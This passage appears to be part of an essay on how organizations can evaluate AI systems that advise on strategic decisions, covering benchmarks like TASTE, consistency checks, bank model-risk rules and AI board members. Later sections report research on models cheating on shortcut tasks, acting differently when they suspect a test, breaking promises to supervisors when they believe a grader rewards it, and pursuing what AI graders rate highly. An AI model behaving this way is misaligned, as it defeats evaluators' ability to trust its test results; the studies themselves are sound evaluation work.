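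*Eliciting predictions and recommendations for decision making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) considers asking a single expert for a recommendation instead of forecasts. It shows that a decision-maker can often set the expert's reward so that the expert does best by recommending the option the decision-maker would prefer. For example, a board that wants the highest expected profit could pay its adviser a small share of the profit. This gives the adviser a reason to be honest but doesn't ensure that the adviser has good judgment.

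### Decisions that organizations could randomize

Companies make many small choices on which a random draw would risk little, though no board would commit $1.8 billion to a foreign market because of a 10% draw.

Pilots are the most natural place to start. Suppose a retailer has 40 candidate towns for ten trial stores, and an AI system forecasts first-year sales in each. The retailer could choose towns at random, giving the 20 with the highest forecasts a 40% chance each of getting a store and the other 20 a 10% chance. It would then open about eight stores in the first group and two in the second, and weight their results by 2.5 and 10 respectively. Without the random draw, it would never find out whether the AI's forecasts for the second group were too low.

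Choosing at random costs little when two plans are nearly tied. If a committee expects a profit of $50 million from one plan and $49 million from another, a 90/10 draw costs it an expected $100,000, and a coin flip costs $500,000. The coin flip also gives both results the same weight of two, which makes the estimates more reliable. A near-tie is a useful test when the AI strongly prefers one plan, because the committee can try that plan without going against its own judgment.

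Timing may be the easiest thing to randomize when a company intends to do everything on a list. A retailer that plans to enter 12 cities over two years could draw lots for the order. Cities still waiting for a store would show roughly what would have happened in the others without one, so the retailer could score the AI's forecasts of each store's effect, such as how many customers it takes from online sales. Target gave up this option when it bought all its Canadian leases at once.

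In each case, the company has to fix the odds beforehand and accept the result. If managers redraw whenever they dislike the outcome, nobody knows the true probabilities and the weights are wrong. Companies will also mostly leave only small, reversible choices to chance. An AI system that does well on these has shown that it can choose towns and opening dates, which is weak evidence about whether it should decide to enter a country.

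## Grading judgment by expert opinion when no outcome is available

Some strategic choices never produce a clear result. Suppose a foundation has to choose between two research programmes on preventing AI accidents. If it funds one and no accident follows, the programme may have worked, or there may never have been any danger. Testers can't score a forecast of something nobody will ever observe, so they need another standard, and the obvious one is expert opinion.

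*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used this standard to test how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. A model reads two short proposals and predicts which one an experienced researcher preferred. Its score is the share of 92 such pairs that it gets right.

### How the 92 pairs came about

The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. The team gave it 93 proposals that people had written for four-month projects in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The model inferred questions that might have prompted them, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing safety tests don't cover, and then wrote new proposals to answer those questions. After several rounds of selection, the team had 45 questions with three proposals each.

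Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. They scored each proposal from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (comparable to the work of a full-time safety researcher) and said how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

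The researchers agreed surprisingly little. The table shows how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two colleagues who had discussed the same proposals separately. Guessing would produce a match 50% of the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
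| All | 53% | 49% |

Only strongly confident preferences after discussion were clearly better than guessing, and that result rests on 58 comparisons. Baig and colleagues built their test from these preferences, using only pairs of proposals that the researcher had scored at least two points apart. That left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances reduced the test to 92 pairs from 50 proposals. One researcher supplied the right answer for 38 of these pairs, and three researchers supplied it for 79.

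These filters make the answers more reliable but remove the close calls. A similar test built from the opinions of a company's directors would measure how well an AI system handles choices that at least one director found easy, but boards mostly want help with hard choices.

### Where the human figure of 77% comes from

In most pairs, the two proposals answered different questions, and often only the researcher who supplied the reference answer had rated both. To estimate how well a human expert would do, Baig and colleagues therefore drew a score for each proposal at random from the researchers in the other discussion pair. They counted a draw as agreement if the proposal favored in the reference answer got the higher score, which happened 77% of the time on 85 pairs. They excluded the other seven pairs because they produced only ties.

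The 77% estimate could be too low or too high. Baig and colleagues think it is slightly too low, because a strict rater may have scored one proposal and a generous rater the other. On the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, they found 83% agreement. But the models had to answer all 92 pairs, and if the humans had guessed on the seven ties, their figure would have been about 75%. The estimate also depends on which pairs the team dropped to limit repeated proposals. Other choices would have given anything from 70% to 82%.

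### What a score of 60% shows

Of the 19 models tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best with 60%, followed by Kimi K3 with 59% and Grok 4.5 with 58%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%. If the pairs were independent, the standard error of Fable 5's score would be

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) ≈ 0.051,

or about five percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 50% to 70%. Fable 5 got 55 pairs right. A coin-flipper would do at least that well about 4% of the time, but the best of 19 independent coin-flippers would do so about half the time.

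The true uncertainty is larger because the pairs overlap. Four proposals appear ten times each, so 40 of the 92 pairs depend on researchers' opinions of those four. If ten pairs that share a proposal have a correlation of 0.3, they carry as much information as 2.7 independent pairs, by the formula used earlier for related forecasts. The full set of 92 then carries as much information as about 63 independent pairs, and the interval runs from 48% to 72%.

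Leaving out those four proposals also narrows the gap between people and the best model. On the remaining 52 pairs, the human figure falls to about 70% and Fable 5 gets 62%. Chance could easily explain an eight-point gap on so few pairs. The test is therefore stronger evidence that most models were close to guessing than that experts beat the best model.

The wording of the task also affects the scores. In the main version, Baig and colleagues told each model to predict a particular researcher's taste rather than give its own, but showed it none of that researcher's ratings. When they asked for the model's own judgment instead, Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, while Fable 5 stayed at 60%. An organization choosing between the two by score would have picked a different model depending on the prompt.

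### Newer models in the November rerun

In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models. Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

The earlier results suggest one possible reason, which is that the models often favoured the proposal that answered the question more directly. They did so even though their instructions, which were the same as the human raters', said that every proposal answered its question well enough and that they should judge the idea itself. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 got 31% right when shown the question and 47% when not. On the other 74 pairs, it got 69% right when shown the questions. A model with a stronger preference for direct answers than Fable 5 could score below chance overall.

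Another possibility is that Astra is bad at working out what people want. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to understand what the user wants it to do. That weakness would lower its score on a test of predicting people's preferences, but the description is one reviewer's impression.

Bad luck could also explain a low score, because a model that guesses on 92 pairs will score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. A model that reliably scored below 40% would be useful, because a tester could reverse its answers.

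### What agreement with experts measures

A perfect score would show that a system can predict what these researchers prefer. Its value as evidence of good judgment depends on how often the researchers are right, and the political experts Tetlock studied barely beat chance in their forecasts.

Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability a. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

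a² + (1 − a)² = 0.77,

which gives a ≈ 0.87. A system that always picked the better proposal would match the researchers' answers 87% of the time, which is more often than they match one another. So if experts' mistakes are independent, a system with better judgment than theirs gets a higher score than they do, even though it can't reach 100%.

Experts who read the same papers and trained in the same places probably share some mistakes. Suppose they compare 100 pairs of proposals. In 20 pairs they all prefer the more fashionable proposal even though it is worse, and they are right about the other 80. Graded against their opinions, a perfect judge scores 80% and a system that copies their mistakes scores 100%, so the tester would rate the better system lower. The experts agree on every pair, just as they would if they were always right, so the tester can't detect the shared mistakes from how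 often they agree.

Training a system on expert ratings could make this worse, because it would learn the raters' tastes along with whatever they know. *TIGER* (2026) reports training a separate model on the ratings of each of two PhD researchers and three AI systems. In every case, the model trained on a rater's own ratings predicted that rater's preferences best. For the second researcher, that model was right 80% of the time, compared with 75% for the model trained on the first researcher's ratings and 46% for one trained on an AI system's. The two researchers' preferences therefore had a good deal in common, which could reflect shared knowledge or shared taste.

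Something similar happened when Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' ratings. Many models just noted which techniques each researcher liked. One justified its choice partly on the grounds that a certain researcher marks down ideas that rely heavily on synthetic data.

Baig and colleagues reply that a model that predicts expert judgments well could substitute for researchers' feedback in practice. This is a fair argument for a foundation that would have followed its experts anyway, because it would get much the same advice faster and more cheaply. But the model's accuracy in predicting expert judgments gives the foundation no reason to trust it where it disagrees with the experts, or on questions they have never considered.

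A tester can also examine the AI's disagreements with experts instead of counting them all as errors. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) does this with 80 choices between research directions, drawn from 19 recent machine-learning papers. It doesn't assume that the papers' authors chose correctly, and it separates cases where a model consistently prefers another direction from cases where its choice is unstable. Only the consistent disagreements could reflect better judgment by the AI, so an organization could ask new experts to review those without telling them which side the AI took.

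Expert opinion is not an upper limit on the quality of research ideas. When Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to make models less deceptive, the agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. But these agents could measure their results, so they had less need to judge ideas in advance, as a foundation must when it can't measure results.

Other researchers compare models' judgments with what a field does next, instead of with expert ratings. *TastyBench* (2025) asks models to predict how quickly papers gain citations, but acknowledges that this measure may be flawed. *IdeaTaste* (2026) has models write proposals using only literature up to 2025 and compares them with papers the same fields published in 2026. In a blind review, experts gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. *IdeaTaste* interprets this as a sign of weak ideas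 rather than overlooked opportunities. That may be right, but reviewers who shared their field's blind spots would also have rated an overlooked opportunity poorly.

### Checking whether forecasts fit together

A tester can find some mistakes without experts or outcomes, by checking whether a system's answers contradict one another. Suppose an adviser makes these forecasts about a new market:

| Event | Forecast |
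|---|---|
| A rival starts a price war | 40% |
| The venture makes a profit if there is a price war | 20% |
| The venture makes a profit if there is no price war | 60% |
| The venture makes a profit | 60% |

The first three forecasts imply that the chance of a profit is

0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.44.

The adviser said 60%, so even a tester who knows nothing about the market can tell that at least one of the four forecasts must be wrong.

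The size of the contradiction can be measured in money. Suppose the adviser will trade at prices that match its forecasts. A trader sells it, for 60 cents, a contract that pays $1 if the venture makes a profit. The trader then buys two contracts from the adviser, one that pays $1 for a profit with a price war (8 cents) and one that pays $1 for a profit without one (36 cents). Whatever happens, the $1 payments cancel out and the trader keeps 16 cents. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) use this kind of guaranteed profit to score AI systems in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They found that systems with more consistent forecasts also tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known.

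However, a consistent forecaster can still be wrong. The adviser could fix the contradiction by lowering its overall forecast to 44%, or by raising its forecast for a profit during a price war from 20% to 60%, which would mean assuming that a price war does no harm. Either correction would pass the check. So would an adviser that knows nothing about the market and answers 50% to all four questions. If developers trained their systems to pass such checks, consistency might also stop being a sign of accuracy.

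Similar checks work for recommendations. Baig and colleagues showed each pair of proposals in both orders, since the order shouldn't affect the answer. Reversing it changed Qwen3.7-Max's stated probability by an average of 25 percentage points, compared with 16 when the question was repeated in the same order. For Fable 5, both figures were about four. Models that were less sensitive to the order tended to score higher (a correlation of −0.46), but with only 19 models the 95% interval runs from about −0.76 to −0.01.

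A board could run this check in an afternoon by giving a system the same two market-entry plans in both orders. If the recommendation changes, the board learns that the system judged the same plans inconsistently, and it doesn't have to wait ten years to see how the plans turn out.

### Letting a later AI system grade today's advice

An organization could also postpone the grading until there is an AI system it trusts more. Suppose a foundation's AI adviser recommends one of two research programmes today and gives a 70% chance that an AI grader in 2031 will agree with the choice. The foundation seals the recommendation, the forecast and all the papers the adviser used. In 2031 the grader reads the file and judges which programme was the better choice. The foundation can then calculate a Brier score for the adviser's forecast, as it would for a forecast of any other event.

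This turns a question without an observable outcome into an ordinary forecasting question. The foundation immediately gets a probability that a better-informed judge would approve of the plan. It also doesn't have to wait until 2031 for its first results, because this year's best system could grade advice that an older one gave last year.

A later grader would have facts that today's experts can only guess at. Baig and colleagues used an AI model to classify 129 disagreements between their researchers by main cause. In 23% of them, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. Later experiments could settle many of these. Another 17% arose because someone had misread a proposal, and 9% because someone didn't know about earlier work. A careful, well-read grader should avoid both mistakes. But in 21% of cases, the researchers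 disagreed about how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count, or about how well a proposal met those criteria. New facts would settle only part of that. Unless the foundation stated its priorities in the file, the grader would apply its own.

Delayed grading also assumes that the later system will be a better judge, but a newer model doesn't necessarily have better judgment. Opus 5 scored 51% on TASTE, no better than Opus 4.5 from eight months earlier, and Astra is newer than both. The foundation would need evidence of the grader's judgment before relying on its grades, which is the same problem it had with the original system. It could test the grader on old decisions whose results are known, but the grader may have read about those results. The grader may also judge a sound decision harshly because it ended badly, as people did in the experiments on outcome bias.

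How useful a grade is depends mostly on how often the grader approves bad advice. Suppose half of all advice is good and the grader approves 90% of the good advice. If the grader also approves 20% of the bad advice, an approved recommendation has a 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) = 82% chance of being good. If the bad advice appeals to the grader and 80% of it is approved, that chance falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40) = 53%, so the grade is almost no help because the chance was already 50% without it.

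Advice could appeal to the grader in this way if the adviser and the grader share a developer and similar training data, and therefore make similar mistakes. It could also happen if the developer rewards the adviser for good grades, since persuasive presentation may earn them as easily as sound reasoning. Mowshowitz writes that Astra already seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when that isn't what the user intended. A foundation could reduce the risk by using graders from several developers and having people check a random sample of the grades. For questions with no observable outcome, the checkers would again be giving expert opinions.

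## How banks test risk models, and what happens when the model changes

A bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies must hold capital, meaning money of its own that can absorb losses. Since the 1990s, supervisors have let some banks calculate part of this requirement with their own risk models. This gives a bank a reason to choose a model that underestimates losses, so supervisors count how often losses exceed the model's forecast and require the bank to hold more capital if this happens too often.

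The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of bank supervisors, designed a test for banks' risk models. Each day the bank states its value at risk, the loss it expects to exceed on only 1% of trading days. In the original framework, the bank then compares this figure with the next day's profit or loss. Bankers call this backtesting, but it is a prospective test because the bank makes each forecast before it knows the outcome.

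If the value at risk is $10 million and the bank loses $12 million the next day, that counts as an exception. A correct model should produce about 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, or roughly a year. The current rules from BIS sort the results into three zones (the middle one used to be called yellow):

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
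| Amber | 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 | 1.70, 1.76, 1.83, 1.88 or 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

The capital requirement is roughly the multiplier times the bank's estimate of its losses in bad markets. If that estimate is $100 million, the bank needs about $150 million in capital in the green zone, $170 million after five exceptions and $200 million after ten. A poor record therefore makes the model more expensive to use, well before anyone has proved that it is wrong.

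Counting exceptions is a crude way to score forecasts. A loss one dollar above the value at risk counts the same as a loss a billion dollars above it, and a bank could avoid exceptions by reporting an absurdly high value at risk every day. Banks have little reason to do this, because higher risk estimates also require them to hold more capital. A company that judged an AI adviser by how often losses exceeded the adviser's stated worst case would need a similar deterrent, because an adviser could earn a perfect record by predicting ruin for every plan.

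### How often the zones mislead

If exceptions are independent and each day has a probability p of producing one, the chance of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is

C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For a correct model, p is 0.01, and adding up the chances of zero to four exceptions gives 89.2%. The remaining 10.8% of correct models leave the green zone through bad luck. A model with 98% coverage has twice as many bad days as it should, but it still has a good chance of passing:

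| Days on which losses stay within the forecast | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |

A green result is therefore fairly weak evidence that a model is accurate. If a supervisor thinks a model is equally likely to have 99% or 98% coverage, a green year raises the probability that coverage is 99% from 50% to only 67%. A red result is much more informative, since a correct model gets one about once in 4,000 years.

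Stricter limits would flag more bad models, but also more good ones. If the green zone ended at two exceptions, only 12% of models with 98% coverage would stay in it, but 46% of correct models would fall outside it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* discusses both errors. The zones are a compromise between them, and the amber zone is for results that either a good or a bad model could easily produce.

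In practice, one crisis can cause several exceptions in the same fortnight, so 250 days often provide less evidence than the calculation assumes.

A company could apply the same test to an AI adviser by asking it to estimate a worst-case loss for every plan, which only 1% of such plans should exceed. At one decision a quarter, collecting 250 outcomes would take 62.5 years. After ten years and 40 decisions, an adviser with correct estimates would have a 67% chance of no exceptions (losses larger than estimated), while one with twice the expected rate of exceptions would have a 45% chance. Ten years without an exception would therefore give the company little evidence of which kind of adviser it had.

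Banks can also more easily separate a forecast from what people do afterwards. A trader may sell a falling share at noon, which makes the morning's forecast look too pessimistic. Because market prices are public, the bank can still calculate what the original portfolio would have lost if nobody had traded. Target had no comparable way to work out what its Canadian plan would have earned with better execution.

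### American guidance on model risk

Many bank models take much longer to show their errors. A model that predicts whether people will repay their mortgages may take years. In April 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7, which advises banks on how to examine such models in the meantime. It recommended that banks have their models independently challenged, compare forecasts with outcomes, and validate models again after material changes.

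The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and a third regulator, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. It keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed if they find a serious fault.

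The regulators still recommend comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes. Where a model relies heavily on expert judgment, this comparison also helps check that judgment. They generally expect banks to validate a model before first using it. How often banks repeat the validation depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. If a bank urgently needs a model that it hasn't finished validating, it can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. The regulators also suggest further analysis when a bank extends a model to a new purpose, because even a sound model is risky when people misapply it.

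Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the revision as giving banks more flexibility. Regulators won't criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents that act on their own as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for them. The guidance therefore covers a bank's statistical model for approving loans but not a language model that advises its board on buying a rival. According to a critical article in American Banker, this left bankers to sort out many concerns about AI by themselves.

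In November, the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for its bank examiners. The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", following a presidential order, but it covers ordinary uses such as lending and fraud detection. Under its main principle, controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, however simple or advanced the technology is. For example, a simple program that can make payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

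According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework also suggests that banks reassess each use of AI after a material change. Banks may adapt their validation to how fast a system changes and to whether an outside supplier keeps updating it. But the framework sets no enforceable standards, so it has no counterpart to the Basel multipliers, which rise automatically when a model performs badly.

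Companies outside banking can adopt effective challenge without waiting for outcomes. They could give someone outside the team that wants the AI adviser the authority to stop its use. This would help catch poor reasoning and unsuitable uses, but the challenger would still have to rely on their own judgment of whether the advice is good.

### Versions that last ten weeks

A bank can use the same risk model for years, but AI developers replace their models within months. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and its assessment of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November. Mythos 5 was thus the newest version for 84 days and Mythos 5.1 for 69.

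A company that makes four strategic decisions a year would make fewer than one in that time. There is barely time to test even short-term forecasts, since ForecastBench ranks a system only after 50 days. By then, Mythos 5.1 had less than three weeks left as the newest version.

Evaluators have to work with evidence they can collect quickly. For Mythos 5.1, METR had access to the model for ten business days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. For Mythos 5.2, METR recorded its observations on 23 September, using an early snapshot, nearly seven weeks before the model came out.

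METR found Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". (Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards.) Exercising strategic judgment is not a verifiable task. In June, on an open-ended research task, METR had seen Mythos 5 make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. A board would care about this weakness, and better results on verifiable tasks don't show whether the later versions still have it.

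The adviser can also change while the model stays the same. Yanjie He found large differences in accuracy between prompts for the same policy questions. A track record therefore applies to the whole system, including the instructions, search tools and documents the model is given. Rewriting a standard prompt may change the quality of the advice a company gets as much as switching models does.

A company could keep using the version it has tested, but it would give up any improvements, and most suppliers eventually withdraw old models. It would also have to keep that version for many years to collect enough outcomes, and by then its rivals would have far more capable AI systems.

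### How much of the old record still counts

The case for carrying evidence over to a new version is that successive versions come from the same developer and usually have similar training data and methods, so they probably share many strengths and faults. If a model has given sensible advice on 100 market entries, it would be strange to ignore that record when judging its successor, especially if the alternative is to choose by benchmark rank or the supplier's reputation.

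Developers reason this way about safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment, meaning harmful aims that testers have missed, unlikely in the current ones. Evidence of problems also affects how later models are judged. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", because disclosures about incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

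But a new version can differ in ways nobody expects. The *Risk Report* itself lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow. Claude Opus 5's score on TASTE also suggests that newer versions don't always have better judgment.

A company can allow for this by giving old outcomes less weight. Suppose each change of version multiplies the weight of all earlier outcomes by d, and the company makes k decisions with each version. If results were immediate, the total weight of its record could never exceed

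k(1 + d + d² + …) = k / (1 − d).

With a new version every ten weeks and four decisions a year, k is about 0.77. Even if the company keeps 90% of the weight at each change, its record will never count for more than 7.7 decisions with the current version. If results take two years to arrive, each decision is already about ten versions old when its result comes in, and the limit falls to 7.7 × 0.9¹⁰, or 2.7. To reach the 153 decisions needed to recognize a 60% adviser, the company would have to assume that almost nothing relevant changes between versions.

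The right discount is hard to know, but comparing the two versions' answers gives some idea. Suppose the old version was right on 60 of 100 yes-or-no decisions, and the new one, given the same papers, agrees with it on 95. Only five answers differ, so the new version must have been right on between 55 and 65 of the decisions. If it agrees on only 80, the range is 40 to 80, so the new version could be anything from a very good adviser to one worse than a coin flip.

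So the old version's record is most useful when the new version is nearly the same. A much better version has to disagree with the old one often, and the old record alone can't show whether those disagreements are improvements.

Banks can do better than this, because they can run a new risk model on the past 250 days and count its exceptions at once. A simple statistical model uses only the data the bank gives it, though its designers may have adjusted it to fit past losses. Temporal leakage could make the same test unreliable for a new language model, whose training data may include the results. Comparing two versions therefore works best on decisions whose results never became public.

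A company might instead keep a track record for its procedure, such as "use this supplier's newest model with these instructions and these checks". People judge consulting firms in a similar way, although the consultants come and go. Such a record can cover decades. But it describes the average quality of many versions, and a board about to delegate a large decision needs to know whether the current version is unusually bad.

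Some evidence suggests that an AI model's behaviour can change sharply from one version to the next. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat by taking a shortcut. Telling Fable 5.1 that it was in a benchmark reduced its cheating rate only from 57% to 53%, but the same notice reduced Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%. Four days earlier, peralice had published results suggesting that such notices often make little difference. The new experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative, but a tester who had relied on results from Fable 5.1 would have wrongly expected the notice to have little effect on Fable 5.2.

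### When a system suspects a test

The change in Fable 5.2 also raises a problem even for records from a single version, because a test predicts later behaviour only if the system behaves much the same when it isn't being tested.

Anthropic looked for signs of this in its November 2026 audit of Mythos 5.2. An investigator used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

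cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. That matters more than the 43%. Suppose an adviser admits the weaknesses of its plan in 95% of cases when it suspects a test and in 80% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test 43% of the time, its score will be

0.43 × 95% + 0.57 × 80% ≈ 86%,

compared with 80% in ordinary use. If suspicion made no difference to its candour, the score would be accurate however often the model suspected a test. The 43% also comes from safety audits, and a model may be more or less suspicious of a routine business question.

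Reinforcement learning may make the problem worse. A grader, usually automated, scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do what the developers want, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that learned either one will behave the same way and build the same track record.

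Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and made two copies of each. They further trained one copy on invented documents claiming that the grader rewards honesty while OpenAI's leadership cares more about completing tasks, and the other on documents claiming the reverse. Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

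| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completing the task | When it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's behavior depended much more on what it believed about the grader. Højmark and colleagues found a similar upward trend on average across 14 coding tests. These results show that further training can change why a model behaves well while its ordinary test results look the same. They can't be used to estimate how often a released model would break a promise, because these versions of o3 had no safety training and the researchers had planted false beliefs in them.

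An AI strategy adviser could have a similar weakness if executives' ratings shaped its training. On most questions, executives will like the advice that serves the company, but sometimes the best advice is unwelcome, such as telling a chief executive to abandon a favourite expansion. A tester should therefore include past decisions on which the popular option turned out badly, and look at the adviser's results on those separately.

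Delegation can also change the conditions under which an adviser earned its record. During a trial, people read and score every recommendation, but they may stop once the trial ends. A company can make the two situations more alike by testing on live decisions, as in shadow deployment, and by scoring outcomes the same way after it delegates.

### From small decisions to large ones

Most organizations will try an AI system on small decisions first. This limits the damage from mistakes and produces outcomes faster, but they may learn little about how well the system makes large decisions.

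Suppose an AI system has approved 300 purchases of $1,000 each without a serious mistake. A statistical rule of thumb is that after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Here the limit is 1%. If a serious mistake wastes the whole $1,000, the expected loss is at most about $10 per purchase, which most companies would accept.

At the same failure rate, a $1.8 billion decision like Target's has an expected loss of up to $18 million. To bring that limit down to $10, the system would need a record of 540 million decisions without a serious mistake. A board needs far less certainty than that, and it would weigh the $18 million against the expected gain. But a failure rate too small to matter for purchases can matter a great deal for a market entry.

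The failure rate is also unlikely to stay the same. Choosing a country to expand into requires different knowledge from buying office equipment, and the outcome also depends on how rivals may respond. Under the 2026 guidance, a bank that used a model for something this different from its original purpose would be expected to consider a new analysis, and might well decide that the old record hardly applied.

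A company could raise the system's limit gradually, with automatic consequences like those in the Basel rules. For example, the system could start with a limit of $1 million per decision, which would double after every 50 decisions with acceptable results and halve after a bad run or a change of version. Reaching $1.8 billion would take 11 doublings, or 550 decisions, even with no setbacks. At 50 decisions a year, that would take 11 years, and a new version every ten weeks would repeatedly halve the limit during that time. The last doublings would be the slowest, because a retailer may make 50 decisions a year worth $1 million each but hardly ever makes one worth $900 million.

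## AI systems on boards and in cabinets, and the evidence offered for them

A few organizations have brought AI systems into the meetings where people make the largest decisions, without starting with smaller ones. An Abu Dhabi conglomerate, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund and the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have each announced such an appointment. People still take part in every decision, so none of the three has fully delegated to AI, but each had to give some reason to expect good advice from its system.

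### An observer at IHC

In February 2024, IHC, an investment company in Abu Dhabi, announced that an AI system called Aiden Insight would attend its board meetings as a non-voting observer (IHC, 2024). Aiden's tasks included assessing risk and supporting strategic planning. IHC said in Aiden's favour that the system could instantly analyse decades of business data, used the UAE's largest AI computing system, and was being built by the technology company G42 with Microsoft. No earlier forecasts or recommendations by Aiden with known results have been found.

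Aiden first attended a board meeting that May. In November, IHC (2024) published a list of Aiden's recommendations, which included creating a task force to collect overdue payments, using more AI in several departments, refinancing expensive debt, investing in high-growth sectors such as property and technology, and going ahead with a share buyback. An outsider could score few of these recommendations. IHC didn't forecast how much money the task force would recover or by when, and advice to invest in fast-growing sectors is hard to get wrong.

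IHC also reported that its revenue rose 49.4% and its profit after tax 18.3% in the first nine months of the year. Those results came before the November recommendations, and Aiden first attended a board meeting in the fifth of those months. In February 2025, the chief executive, Syed Basar Shueb, said that executives had adopted and implemented Aiden's recommendations. IHC (2025) also named a different developer, aleria, than it had before. Adoption shows that the executives trusted the advice. To find out whether that trust was justified, IHC would have needed to record beforehand what each recommendation was supposed to achieve.

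IHC unveiled a new version, Aiden Insight 2.0, in May 2025, according to Aletihad's *International Holding Company unveils next-gen AI observer* (2025). IHC's latest known statements about the system are from around that time, so it's unclear whether Aiden still attends board meetings. There is no known scored record of either version.

### A vote for SKAI

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, went further and gave its system a vote. SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) joined the board on 26 September 2025. Marabai (2025), in *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*, reports that it can vote on strategic and financial matters. The reasons that Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) gives for trusting SKAI are much like IHC's. SKAI uses a Kazakh language model, runs on a powerful supercomputer inside the country, and can analyse the board's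 decisions since 2008.

*Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025) describes SKAI's first meeting, in October 2025. SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had grown by 75% in a year, from 411 billion to 721 billion tenge. The percentage is correct, but calculating it takes no strategic judgment. SKAI also forecast that the fund would significantly exceed its purchasing plan for the year. That is closer to a test of judgment, though an easy one, because by October the fund could count on a large locomotive deal. The forecast also can't be given a Brier score, because SKAI gave no probability and "significantly" is too vague to score.

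By the end of the year, SKAI had taken part in six of seven meetings. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, the board considered 79 issues at 21 meetings in 2025, so at the average rate six meetings would have covered about 23. At 79 issues a year, the fund could collect 153 decisions in about two years, while a company making four a year would need about 38 years. But many of the 79 issues were routine, such as approving an annual report, and would reveal little about strategic judgment.

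SKAI has little influence on any one decision. The board has eight members including SKAI and decides by simple majority, so if everyone votes, SKAI can change the result only when the other seven split four to three. This limits the damage from a bad vote by SKAI, but it also means that the success or failure of a project the board approved is mostly evidence about the judgment of the seven people.

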